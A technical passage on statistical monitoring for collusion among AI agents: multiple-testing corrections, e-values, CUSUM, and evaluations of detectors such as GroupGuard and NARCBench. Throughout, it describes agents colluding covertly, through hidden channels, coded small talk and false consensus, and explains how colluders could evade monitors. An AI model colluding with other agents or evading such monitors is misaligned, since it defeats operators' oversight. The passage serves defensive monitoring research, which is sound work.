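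The count does not show whether any agents are conspiring, or which ones. It also misses conspirators who divide up the work and behave differently, because each is counted as an independent decision-maker.

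## Narrowing the candidate groups before testing

A monitor that tests every pair among 1,200 agents runs 719,400 tests, many of them on pairs that have never shared a task, a tool or a message. If it tested only 6,000 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold for a 5% family-wise rate would fall from a z-score of 5.3 to 4.3. Whether the lower threshold is valid depends on how the monitor picks the 6,000 pairs.

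### A choice that ignores the test score

The wrong way is to score every pair, keep the 6,000 highest and correct for 6,000 tests. Every honest pair above 4.3 is still on the list, so the search produces

719,400 × 0.05 / 6,000 ≈ 6

false flags on average instead of 0.05.

To choose pairs for testing safely, the monitor must use information that is independent of the test score among honest pairs (Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber, 2010, *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*). Each honest pair on the list then has the intended 0.05 / 6,000 chance of being flagged, and the dropped pairs can't cause false flags because the monitor never tests them. Among colluding pairs, that information should be related to the score, or the filter will be as likely to drop a colluding pair as an honest one.

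Bourgon and colleagues filtered 12,625 genes before testing which ones differed in activity between 37 leukaemia patients with a certain mutation and 42 without it. A gene whose activity barely varies across all 79 patients is unlikely to differ much between the two groups, so they dropped the genes with the lowest overall variance. This raised the number of discoveries by up to 50%. Dropping half the genes at random cut discoveries by about half, and dropping more than a quarter of the genes based on average activity also reduced them.

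A filter can break the rule without using the test score directly. In one of their examples, an analyst ignores the real groups, lets a program sort the patients into two clusters, and keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters. If the clusters match the real groups, the filter and the test are the same calculation. A collusion monitor would make a milder form of this mistake if it picked the pairs of agents that exchange the most messages and then tested how often both agents in a pair are active at the same time, because agents have to be active to send messages. If those two scores had a correlation of 0.5 among honest pairs, keeping the top 6,000 pairs would produce about 2.6 false flags per search.

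An operator can check for this problem in honest records. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) shows that the correction is biased unless the filter is equally likely to remove an honest case whatever its p-value. The p-values of honest pairs that pass the filter should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near zero, the operator can run the filter as part of the search on every honest data set, which automatically accounts for the filter's selection.

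False discovery control also requires checking how the remaining scores depend on one another, because filtering can change this dependence even when each score on its own behaves correctly. Bourgon and colleagues did not find this to be a serious problem with gene data, but they suggest the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure where it is.

### Agents with an opportunity to collude

An operator usually knows which agents can reach one another. It can link two agents if they share a channel, a tool, a task or an owner, and test only linked pairs. With ten contacts per agent, there are

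1,200 × 10 / 2 = 6,000 linked pairs

Narrowing the search reduces the number of observations the monitor needs by about a third at 50% power and about 27% at 90% power, compared with searching all pairs. It also raises the monitor's chance of catching a linked colluding pair with an average z-score of 5.0 from 40% to 76%.

Narrowing the candidates helps more with larger groups. Suppose the monitor tests a group of five only if its members are all linked, directly or through one another. With ten contacts per agent, there are at most about 8.5 million such groups instead of 2.1 × 10¹³. The threshold falls from 7.8 to 5.7, and the number of observations needed at 50% power falls by nearly half. The monitor can still test a conspiracy that works through a go-between.

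The links should come from permissions and task assignments, not from the behaviour under test. Even then, a restriction by task or owner can break the independence rule. In the earlier example of 120 teams, the monitor flagged half of honest teammate pairs but only 1% of honest pairs overall, so a search limited to linked pairs has to take its honest baseline from linked pairs.

This method misses colluders that use a channel the operator doesn't log. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set up the agents to work independently, so a list of their authorised contacts would have been empty. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), a single agent created the secret message board where the others gathered. For colluding pairs with an average z-score of 5.0, testing only linked pairs catches more collusion than testing all pairs if at least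 about 52% of the colluding pairs are linked. An operator has little basis for estimating that share, since agents concealing collusion have a reason to avoid logged channels.

### Giving likelier groups more of the error budget

The operator can still test unlinked pairs if it divides the 5% between linked and unlinked pairs, as it can between group sizes, and gives linked pairs the larger share. If the 6,000 linked pairs get 4% and the other 713,400 pairs get 1%, the thresholds are 0.04 / 6,000 for each linked pair and 0.01 / 713,400 for each unlinked pair.

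The table compares the three policies for a colluding pair with an average z-score of 5.0.

| Policy | z-score needed, linked | z-score needed, unlinked | Chance of catching a linked pair | Chance of catching an unlinked pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for all | 5.27 | 5.27 | 40% | 40% |
| Linked pairs only | 4.31 | never tested | 76% | 0% |
| Four-fifths for linked pairs | 4.36 | 5.55 | 74% | 29% |

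The weighted search has about two percentage points less power on linked pairs than testing only linked pairs does, but 29 points more on unlinked pairs. That looks like a good tradeoff unless the operator is nearly certain that colluders will use known channels.

Bourgon and colleagues point out that filtering is nearly a special case of weighting, in which every case that passes gets the same weight and the rest get zero. Weights must follow the same rule as filters. The operator can derive them from data independent of honest pairs' scores, but it can't raise a pair's weight because the pair appears to be colluding.

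Poorly chosen weights reduce the search's power to detect collusion but don't add false alarms. Detecting colluders in a low-weight class, such as agents with different owners and no common tool, takes stronger evidence than it would in an unweighted search. Agents that know the weights can recruit fellow colluders from that class.

### Groups that met too rarely to be significant

The monitor can leave some groups out of the count without missing any significant result, because no possible data could make those groups significant. Suppose a platform holds 100 work sessions in a month, each with a different set of agents, and log entries are missing after 20 of them. For each pair of agents, the monitor checks whether the sessions they both attended include more of those 20 than chance would produce. The standard method is Fisher's exact test, which treats the number of shared sessions and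 the total of 20 as fixed.

If a pair attended x sessions together, the most suspicious result is that entries were missing after all x. Its p-value is

(20 choose x) / (100 choose x)

The lowest p-value a pair of agents can get depends on how many sessions they shared. For two shared sessions the minimum is 0.038, and for nine it is 8.8 × 10⁻⁸. The Bonferroni threshold for testing all pairs is 7.0 × 10⁻⁸, so two agents would have to attend at least ten sessions together before the monitor could flag them.

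In 1990 the statistician Tarone noticed that the correction for multiple tests can leave out pairs that can't reach the threshold. Such pairs can't cause a false flag, so they add nothing to the union bound. But removing them raises the p-value threshold, and some of them might then be able to reach it. The monitor therefore has to find a cut-off that removes only pairs that still can't reach the raised threshold. The next table does this with invented attendance figures.

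| Shared sessions | Lowest possible p-value | Pairs with at least this many | 0.05 divided by that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 12,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 700 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The cutoff here is seven shared sessions. Testing only the 2,000 pairs that meet it gives a threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. All of these pairs can reach that threshold, but a pair with six shared sessions can't get a p-value below 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The threshold is about 360 times as high as the one for testing all pairs. Suppose agents 17 and 402 attended nine sessions together and entries were missing after eight of them. Their p-value is 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the monitor flags them, which it wouldn't do under the full Bonferroni correction.

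Pairs can be selected by their records without invalidating the test if the selection uses only the lowest p-value each pair could reach. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (Llinares, Sugiyama and Borgwardt, 2014) explains that this value depends only on the totals, which Fisher's test already takes as given. For example, selecting a pair because it shared nine sessions does not change the chance that an honest pair would get eight bad ones among them.

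The method is most useful for large groups. Terada, Okada-Hatakeyama and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical significance of combinatorial regulations*, applied it to transcription factors, the proteins that control how active genes are and often work in combinations of more than three. Their algorithm, the limitless-arity multiple-testing procedure (LAMP), can count the testable combinations of every size because adding a member to a group never increases the number of sessions that all its members attended. If a pair attended fewer than seven sessions together, the search can skip every larger group that contains it. Retailers use the same shortcut to find products that customers often buy together.

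Suppose 1,000 larger groups also attended at least seven sessions together. The monitor then tests 3,000 groups of all sizes at a threshold of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and still flags agents 17 and 402. The ordinary Bonferroni correction for all group sizes would require a p-value of at most 2.9 × 10⁻³⁶³. With 100 sessions, the lowest possible p-value is about 2 × 10⁻²¹, so a search using it could never flag any group.

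Llinares and colleagues sped up the search for the cut-off. The original LAMP starts with a high cut-off and lowers it step by step, listing all the qualifying groups each time. Their version starts low and stops listing as soon as there are too many groups for that cut-off to be the right one. It was at least ten times as fast in 17 of 18 test cases. In a data set with 44,504 features, the cut-off was 41 joint occurrences.

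LAMP works badly when many agents always appear together. Twenty agents that attend the same nine sessions form over a million groups with identical records, and the cut-off has to rise to ten sessions to exclude them. *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024) criticises LAMP for still testing each remaining pattern as a separate hypothesis, which reduces power. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) combines Tarone's idea with shuffling, which accounts for the overlap between groups.

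Honest agents can also trigger false alarms when they attend the same risky sessions. If log entries go missing mostly during server repairs, two honest repair agents will share many bad sessions. *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (2015) extends the method to tests that make comparisons within groups of similar cases, so a monitor could compare repair sessions only with other repair sessions.

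Tarone's method needs a score with a limited number of possible values, such as a count. A bell-curve score has no upper limit, so any pair could reach significance and none can be excluded in advance. Although the excluded pairs could not have reached significance in this test, some of them may be colluding. The test completely misses agents that act in concert without attending the same sessions, as well as thirty conspirators who rotate so that no two of them meet more than twice. Finding them takes a different score, such as a sum of weak evidence over many groups.

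### Why growing groups from suspicious pairs fails

LAMP skips any group whose members rarely met, even if every pair in it looks suspicious. Many quicker searches instead start with high-scoring pairs and add agents one at a time, so they never reach a group whose pairs all look normal.

Suppose each of three agents attends 200 of 1,000 sessions. If they choose at random, any two will share about 40 sessions, and all three will be present at about eight. If the three instead collude so that every pair shares the same 40 sessions, each pair's overlap still matches the honest average, but the trio meets 40 times instead of eight. A search that starts with suspicious pairs would miss them because no pair looks unusual. A search of all trios would find them, since the chance of that many meetings among three honest agents is far below the Bonferroni threshold for trios.

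A colluding trio can hide in voting data in the same way. Three agents could each vote yes half the time while keeping their total number of yes votes even in every round. Any two of them would then agree half the time, as independent voters would, so no amount of data on pairs would reveal the collusion. But any two of their votes determine the third. Three honest agents voting at random would produce an even number of yes votes in 33 consecutive rounds only about once in 8.6 billion cases, which is rare enough to pass the threshold for testing all 287 million trios.

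*Detecting informative higher-order interactions in statistically validated hypergraphs* (2021) tests groups directly for this reason. It also describes the opposite error, in which a rule that reports fully linked trios flags three agents because each pair meets unusually often, even though the three do not meet unusually often as a group. Colluding agents may also meet alongside different bystanders each time, so that the exact same set never meets twice. *Identifying maximal sets of significantly interacting nodes in higher-order networks* (2022) handles this by looking for a core that recurs within larger gatherings. It can test cores of up to about ten members on an ordinary computer.

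### Testing from large clusters to small ones

A search can also start with the whole population and work down. The operator arranges the agents in a tree, for example with the population at the top, then 120 teams of ten, then the 45 pairs in each team. The monitor first tests whether anyone colludes. If the result is significant, the monitor tests each team, then tests pairs only within the teams with significant results. *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) credits Meinshausen (2008) with proving that this kind of procedure controls the family-wise error rate.

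One way to set the thresholds is to give every cluster a share of the 5% in proportion to the number of pairs it contains:

- the population gets 0.05, which requires a z-score of 1.6
- each team gets 0.05 / 120, or 3.3
- each pair gets 0.05 / 5,400, or 4.3

The levels don't need separate budgets. The monitor tests inside a cluster only after rejecting it, so a false flag can occur only if it first rejects an honest cluster whose parent contains collusion, or the whole population when everyone is honest. These topmost honest clusters do not overlap, so their shares add up to at most 5%.

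Suppose five members of one team collude and their ten pairs have an average z-score of only 2.5. A search of all 719,400 pairs would catch at least one of these pairs about 3% of the time. The team's combined score averages 10 × 2.5 / √45 ≈ 3.7, so it exceeds the team's threshold about 65% of the time, if the pair scores are independent. The monitor may not identify which pair is responsible, but it can identify the team for the operator to examine.

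This works only if the population passes the first test. If the population's score is the sum of all 5,400 pair scores, the conspiracy adds 0.34 standard deviations to it, and the search ends at the first test about 90% of the time. The operator can avoid this by passing the population whenever at least one team's score exceeds 3.3, though the search may then miss weak collusion spread over many teams.

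Hierarchical tests come mostly from regression, where variables can be so strongly correlated that nobody can tell which of them matters. Mandozzi and Bühlmann show in *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (2013) that finding the smallest group containing an important variable is still realistic. Their method in *A sequential rejection testing method for high-dimensional regression with correlated variables* (2015) gains power by adjusting the remaining tests as it rejects hypotheses, much as Holm's method does.

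In a collusion search, the tree of candidate groups should be built from the agents' owners, tasks or permissions, or from records not used in the test. *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* gives clustering by correlation as the default. That is safe in regression because the clusters come from the explanatory variables and the test concerns their relation to a separate outcome. But if a monitor's test score is itself a correlation between agents, clustering by correlation groups the agents with the highest scores, and the test then ignores that they were selected this way.

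With any tree, colluders in different branches are hard to find. If two colluders are on different teams, the only group in the tree that contains both is the whole population, so this procedure never tests them as a pair.

### GroupGuard, a two-stage monitor

Two-stage monitors for AI agents usually have a first stage that flags suspects using little compute and a second stage that uses more compute to examine them. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one for teams of language-model agents that answer questions together, where some members secretly cooperate to mislead the rest. The colluding agents may endorse one another to create a false consensus, jointly discredit one other agent, or reject everything that agents outside their group propose.

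In the first stage, an auditor agent labels each message as support, a challenge or neutral information and draws a network of who supports and challenges whom. To find a false consensus, a program looks for tight communities in the support network. A community's suspicion score gives equal weight to two averages:

- loyalty = total support between members / k(k − 1)
- aggression = total challenges to outsiders / (k × number of outsiders)

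where k is the number of members. The auditor passes on communities that score above a threshold.

The second stage uses traps called honeypots, which are multiple-choice questions with answers that range from harmless to malicious. The program selects the questions that best separate malicious agents from benign ones in simulations where the malicious agents are known. If an agent's answers confirm the suspicion, the system permanently cuts that agent's outgoing connections.

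Most experiments used five agents, two of them attackers. Averaged over five sets of questions, detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 88% depending on the model and attack. For false consensus, accuracy was 63.4% with the first stage alone and 83.2% with both. If accuracy counts individual agents, a detector that flagged nobody would score 60%, so nearly all the improvement over that baseline came from the honeypots.

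Tao and colleagues describe no correction for the number of communities the first stage searches. This may matter little in a team of five, which has only 26 possible groups. Their detector had a precision of 78.3% and a recall of 88.8% for false consensus on general-knowledge questions. If these figures count agents, it flagged about 1.8 attackers per team and 0.5 honest agents, which is about 16% of the honest agents. At the same rates, a search of 1,200 agents with five colluders would cut off about four colluders and 196 honest agents.

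They did try teams of 10 and 20 agents and report stable results. But the three accuracy figures for 20 agents (83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0%) are identical to the average detection accuracies for five agents with one of the models, so it is unclear what the larger test measured. Twenty agents are also still far fewer than 1,200.

The design could support a valid correction, because the first stage does not use the honeypot answers. If the first stage flags 40 suspects, a 5% family-wise rate allows a false-positive rate of 0.125% for each. If honest agents chose a malicious answer 10% of the time, independently on each question, three malicious answers in a row would be enough evidence, since an honest agent would have a 0.1% chance of giving them. Those assumptions are strong, because a blunt but honest agent may both challenge its colleagues and choose aggressive answers, and agents that run on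 the same model may all give a malicious answer to the same question.

The second stage can't recover colluders that the first stage misses. GroupGuard's first stage uses only the support and challenges in recorded messages, so it misses agents that use a hidden channel or act together without endorsing one another. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could imitate normal conversation or add noise to avoid detection. A large conspiracy could spread its endorsements and challenges so that no single community stands out.

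## Testing the same groups again and again

Narrowing the candidates makes one search easier, but a monitor on a live platform repeats the search as new records arrive. If it checks all 719,400 pairs among 1,200 agents every hour for 30 days, it runs

719,400 × 24 × 30 ≈ 518 million tests

A per-group false-positive rate of one in a million gives about 0.7 false flags per search, or about 518 a month. That is 121 a week, more than twice what a team reading 50 cases a week can handle. If each check uses only the past hour's records, nearly every flag is for a different pair. If each check uses all the records so far, an honest pair that crosses the threshold tends to stay above it for hours, so the same number of flags comes from fewer pairs.

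### Why honest pairs cross a fixed threshold

Suppose a monitor recalculates a pair's p-value from all its records after every session and flags the pair the first time the p-value is 0.05 or less. Rose and colleagues point out that such a rule will eventually flag a pair by chance alone. For example, agents 17 and 402 have a hundred times as many records at session 10,000 as at session 100. Nearly all the evidence at the later check is new, and the two z-scores have a correlation of only 0.1. The later check therefore has a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The same is true at session 1,000,000 and after every further hundredfold increase in records.

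A stricter threshold only delays the point at which an honest pair's score crosses it. If a monitor applies the Bonferroni threshold of 5.3 to all pairs after each of 1,000 sessions, it flags an average of two or three honest pairs instead of 0.05, even if the scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the problem in software that tracks the quality of language-model output. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous checking raised a false alarm on 3%.

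### Spending the error budget over time

The simplest correction is alpha spending. The operator divides the family-wise error rate α among the checks:

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ α

and each check divides its share among the groups it tests. By the union bound, the chance of any false flag during the whole period is at most α, however the scores depend on one another. The p-values must be accurate at every check, and the operator must set the schedule without looking at the scores.

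Splitting a 5% false-alarm probability equally over 720 hourly checks of all pairs gives each test a p-value threshold of about 9.7 × 10⁻¹¹, or a z-score of 6.4. The monitor then needs about 36% more observations than in a single search to catch a colluding pair 90% of the time. If monitoring has no end date, check number t can receive 5%/(t(t + 1)), because these shares add up to 5% over an endless series of checks. The required z-score then rises from 5.4 at the first check to 7.3 at the 720th.

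Clinical trials use a more refined version. Successive checks share most of their data, so their errors overlap, and accounting for this overlap allows lower thresholds.

### Evidence that can be checked at any time

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the group is honest. The likelihood ratio qualifies. Its honest average is the sum, over all possible records, of

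P(records if honest) × P(records if colluding) / P(records if honest)

The honest probabilities cancel, and the remaining ones add up to 1. The monitor follows a pair over time by multiplying the ratios from successive sessions.

Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's work of 1939, states that for an honest pair

P(evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

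For a 5% error rate, the monitor flags the pair when the evidence reaches 20, and it can check after every session indefinitely. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains this by comparison with gambling, where the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

The proof uses the same idea. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stops on reaching 20. Fair bets cannot raise the gambler's average wealth above 1, whatever the stopping rule. If more than 5% of such gamblers reached 20, their wealth alone would bring the average above 1.

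The bound is fairly tight. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that it is exact for some kinds of evidence that change continuously. Real evidence moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold, so the true error rate is a little below the bound. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who fixes the last session in advance can use a threshold below 20. The operator loses the guarantee if monitoring continues past that session.

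Ville's inequality requires the correct probabilities for honest records, given everything that came before. Similarity between honest agents can make the assumed probabilities wrong. Suppose collusion raises a pair's score by 0.45 standard deviations in each session. An honest pair whose shared model raises its score by 0.3 standard deviations also accumulates evidence of collusion, and passes the threshold for a search of all pairs after about 480 sessions on average. In this example, the monitor eventually flags any honest pair whose score is raised by more than half as much as collusion would raise it.

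*E-valuator* (2025), by Sadhuka and colleagues, applies e-values to software that scores an AI agent's work after each step. The method compares how likely the scores so far would be in a successful run and in an unsuccessful one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes two ways to set E-valuator's threshold for raising an alarm. The standard threshold, 1/α, guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α. A threshold calibrated on past runs catches more failures, but there is a small chance that the sample of past runs will produce a threshold with a false alarm rate above α.

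### Collusion that starts late

Multiplying all the ratios since the first session works badly if a pair of agents is honest for a long time and then begins to collude. Suppose that, on average, the logarithm of the product rises by 0.1 per session when the pair colludes and falls by 0.1 when it works honestly. After 1,000 honest sessions the logarithm is around −100, and the pair would have to collude for about 1,000 sessions to bring it back to zero.

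CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the update as

new total = max(0, old total + log evidence from the latest session)

and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds b. If the pair stays honest, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b sessions. This result assumes independent sessions and known probabilities for honest and colluding behaviour. Under those conditions, no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay.

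The guarantee is weaker than Ville's because a CUSUM monitor eventually flags every honest pair. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that the worst-case false discovery rate and family-wise error rate of a search are therefore both 100%. If nobody colludes and the operator waits for the first alarm, that alarm is certain to be false, even if it takes 10,000 sessions on average to arrive.

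They propose instead limiting errors in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. For 1,200 agents with one session an hour, a CUSUM threshold of ln(518 million) ≈ 20.1 limits the expected number of false alarms across all pairs to at most one a month. In the bell-curve example, the actual number would be about 17 times lower than that limit. Halme and Koivunen note that operators can find a threshold by simulation, and doing so here would shorten the delay by about 28 sessions.

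An operator who wants Ville's lifetime guarantee can also allow for collusion that starts late. Dandapanthula and Ramdas keep a separate evidence total from every possible starting session and take a weighted average, giving session j a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)). If collusion starts at session 1,000, this raises the required log evidence by ln(1,000 × 1,001) ≈ 13.8, which takes about 138 more sessions to collect. A search of all pairs at a 5% family-wise rate would then need about 300 sessions to detect the collusion, compared with about 200 for CUSUM at one false alarm a month.

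### Many groups at once

The union bound extends Ville's inequality to a search over many groups. With K candidate groups, the monitor flags any group whose evidence reaches K/α, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α.

To control the false discovery rate instead, Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Their version, e-BH, ranks the groups from the largest e-value down and flags every group up to the last place r where

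e-value in place r ≥ K / (q × r)

The false discovery rate is at most q however the groups depend on one another, so the operator doesn't need the correction factor of 14.1 that the ordinary procedure requires for 719,400 pairs under arbitrary dependence.

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the short proof. If the procedure raises R flags, every flagged group has an e-value of at least K/(qR). Each honest flagged group therefore makes up 1/R of the flags, which is at most its e-value times q/K. Each honest group's e-value averages at most 1, so the honest groups' combined share of the flags averages at most K × q/K = q. This holds even when groups share agents, because the averages still add up in the same way.

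With running evidence for each pair, the operator can stop and report at any time, but only if the evidence remains valid given the records of all the agents. A ratio that is valid for agents 17 and 402 on their own records may become invalid once the monitor also uses agent 951's records to decide when to stop. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the procedure's actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, so the procedure also misses groups it could have flagged.

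Both rules need a fixed list of groups. On a platform where new groups keep forming, the monitor can use online false discovery control, which decides on each group in turn without knowing how many will follow. In e-LOND, from *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023), the operator chooses weights that add up to 1, and group number t gets the level

q × weight of t × (number of flags so far + 1)

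The monitor flags the group if its e-value is at least 1 divided by this level. The false discovery rate then stays at or below q at every point in the sequence, however the e-values depend on one another. With q = 10% and weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), the 1,000th group needs an e-value of about 10 million if no earlier group was flagged, or about one million if nine were. The older LOND rule, from *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), uses p-values and needs stricter levels when the p-values may depend on one another in any way.

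### How long detection takes

The table shows how many sessions the monitor takes to flag a pair that colludes from its first session and yields 0.1 units of log evidence each time. This number is the required log evidence divided by 0.1.

| What the monitor searches | Limit on false flags | Log evidence needed | Average sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named pair | 5% chance of ever flagging it | 3.0 | 30 |
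| All pairs of 1,200 agents | 50 false flags in total | 9.6 | 96 |
| All pairs of 1,200 agents | 10% false discovery rate, ten pairs flagged | 13.5 | 135 |
| All pairs of 1,200 agents | 5% family-wise rate | 16.5 | 165 |
| All pairs of 30,000 agents | 5% family-wise rate | 22.9 | 229 |

The value needed in the fourth row, for example, is ln(719,400 / 0.05) ≈ 16.5. Searching all pairs takes five and a half times as long as testing one named pair, and making the population 25 times larger adds only 64 sessions.

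These are averages. If the scores follow a bell curve, half of the colluding pairs reach 16.5 in a little under 160 sessions, but about one in ten takes more than 240. A single test at a date fixed in advance would catch half of them after about 139 sessions, so being able to check at any time adds roughly 20 sessions.

The agents do harm while the monitor waits. Halme and Koivunen give a lower limit for the delay of any detection rule when false alarms are rare:

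delay ≥ ln(average time between false alarms) / log evidence per session

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 23 sessions to the average delay in this example. Suppose an operator using CUSUM can choose a threshold that gives 214 false alarms a month, which a team reading 50 cases a week could handle, or a stricter one that gives one a month. The stricter threshold lengthens the average delay from 147 sessions to 201. If a colluding pair steals $1,000 per session, the extra 54 sessions cost $54,000. If one such pair appears each year, the looser threshold is worth its 2,556 extra reviews a year only if each review costs less than about $21.

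The calculation changes if the harm grows over time, for example when one compromised agent recruits others. For losses that grow exponentially with the delay, Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM that adds a constant to the total at every step.

An operator can also begin with measures that are easy to reverse. Idowu and colleagues suggest that overseer agents respond to suspicious coordination by limiting how fast agents can act, randomizing some of their choices, or passing the case to a person. The monitor could slow a pair down when the log evidence reaches 9.6 and stop it at 16.5. In the example, the first intervention would then come about 69 sessions earlier.

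### Agents that do not last long enough

All these delays apply only if the same agents keep meeting. If the platform deletes two agents after they have shared 20 sessions, they yield about 2 units of log evidence, less than a test of one named pair requires. A search of all pairs would catch them in that time only if they produced about 0.8 units per session, eight times as much as in the example.

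The Hugging Face attackers posted their messages over five days. Colluding agents that shared one session an hour for that long would share 120 sessions, and a search of all pairs would catch only about one in five colluding pairs before the five days were over.

Turnover also adds candidate groups. If a platform replaces all 1,200 agents every day, about 21.6 million different pairs work side by side over 30 days. Keeping the family-wise rate at 5% for the month then requires log evidence of 19.9, or 199 sessions, from a pair that exists for at most a day.

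Dandapanthula and Ramdas credit Lee and colleagues (2026) with a method that controls the false discovery rate at each fixed time in networks whose sensors come and go. This keeps the error rate correct as agents join and leave, but it doesn't supply the missing sessions. The operator could instead accumulate evidence about something that outlasts a single agent, such as its owner, its role or the memory file it passes to its successor. Two owners whose agents collude in 20 sessions a day would reach 16.5 in just over eight days. However, an innocent agent may then come under suspicion because of evidence against the agent it replaced.

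As Dandapanthula and Ramdas note, a monitor can also raise an alarm sooner by adding up evidence from the whole population, but the alarm does not identify the colluders.

### Repeated runs of a fixed group

In an experiment, the operator can create more sessions by running the same agents again. Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) takes this approach to AI collusion. According to *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, it combines several text-based tests, over repeated runs with fixed groups, into one sequential test. Fixing the group in advance removes the need to search, which in the example reduces the number of sessions needed from 165 to 30. On a live platform, the operator can rarely repeat runs or fix the group in advance, because tasks don't repeat exactly and nobody has specified which group to test.

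In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) notes that *Audit the Whisper* uses environments without tools and only a fixed family of secret codes. He proposes a detector for tool-using agents owned by different companies, where no one can inspect all the models. It measures statistical dependence between agents' outputs and the outcomes across runs, compares the result with what it gets when identities are shuffled, and adds clues from wording, timing and tool use. A classifier combines these into one score. Ghanem labels the results as placeholders, so they are not evidence of how well the detector works.

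The design uses honest control episodes to set its threshold, with a false-positive limit of 1% or 0.1% per episode. Under conformal calibration, the 0.1% limit requires at least 999 control episodes. If the detector judged one independent episode an hour for 30 days, it would have about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.1% limit, and would average about seven at the 1% limit. These figures assume one decision about the whole population in each episode. A separate decision on every pair would multiply the expected number of false alarms by 719,400.

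*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested a live alarm on committees of three to eight agents. The alarm can sound after any of the four discussion rounds. Its false-alarm budget limits the share of honest discussions that ever set it off, so the budget already accounts for the repeated checks. With a 1% budget, the alarm caught 93% of collusion attempts and sounded in 0.8% of honest discussions. At that rate, a platform that held 1,000 honest discussions a day would have about eight false alarms daily. The median delay in catching collusion was zero rounds, mainly because the probe reacts to the instruction to collude as soon as it arrives.

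## What tests of AI collusion detectors measure

Researchers tested the live alarm on committees of three to eight agents whose members they had chosen, and it went off in 0.8% of honest discussions. To apply that rate to a search for an unknown group among 1,200 agents, an operator needs to know how many groups the rate covers, how many honest discussions it comes from, and whether those discussions resemble the ones on the operator's platform.

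### Four agents, two of them colluding

Rose and colleagues tested their probes on NARCBench, a benchmark in which four language-model agents share a conversation. In a collusion run, two of the four receive secret instructions and a private channel. In an honest run, nobody does. The benchmark has three parts:

- Core has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medical ethics and hiring. A committee votes between two options, and the colluders push for the worse one. The researchers train the probe on this part and test it on fields it has not seen.
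- Transfer has six other kinds of work, including code review and stock picking, with 36 collusion runs and 36 honest runs.
- Stego is a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and passes the count to its partner in coded small talk. It has 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

All four language models in the study reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Core. On Transfer, the best method at a 1% false-positive rate, Deception Split, caught only 38% of the collusion. It subtracts the average of the two lowest suspicion scores from the average of the two highest, so it assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude. The benchmark tests whether a detector can tell that a run contains collusion, not whether it names the right agents.

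One percent of 36 honest runs is less than one run, so a recall of 38% at a 1% false alarm rate means that 38% of the collusion runs scored higher than every honest run. A new honest run from the same source has a 1 in 37 chance of scoring higher than all 36, so the false alarm rate at that threshold averages 2.7%, not 1%. The recall is also uncertain because there are at most 36 collusion runs. Its 95% interval is about 25% to 55%, even if the threshold is exactly right.

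*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* re-ran the benchmark's code on activations released by Rose and colleagues. It reproduced the AUROC of 1.00 on Core, but on Transfer the best method for each model caught only 17% to 23% of the collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate. The reproduction pools all six kinds of work under one threshold, which may explain part of the difference. The paper doesn't state which version of NARCBench it used, but its citation lists six authors, and the first version had only four.

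Rose and colleagues also tested groups of eight agents with two to four colluders. The blackjack results stayed almost perfect. On Transfer, the AUROC of the highest single score fell from 0.84 with two colluders among four agents to 0.51 with two among eight, which is no better than guessing. More honest agents mean more chances for one of them to score high, but if the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, this would lower the AUROC only to about 0.78. So the probe itself may work less well in larger groups. The researchers note that real systems may have hundreds or thousands of agents and leave that case to future work.

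They also asked language models to read the blackjack conversations and flag suspicious games. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 20 games with collusion and all 20 honest ones. After a warning about card counting, it flagged 19 colluding games and nine honest ones. With examples of card-counting conversations, it made no mistakes. With examples from the committee scenarios, it caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games, also without false alarms. Having no false alarms in 20 honest games is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because a monitor with a 14% rate would get the same result about one time in twenty.

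### Committees with an unknown number of colluders

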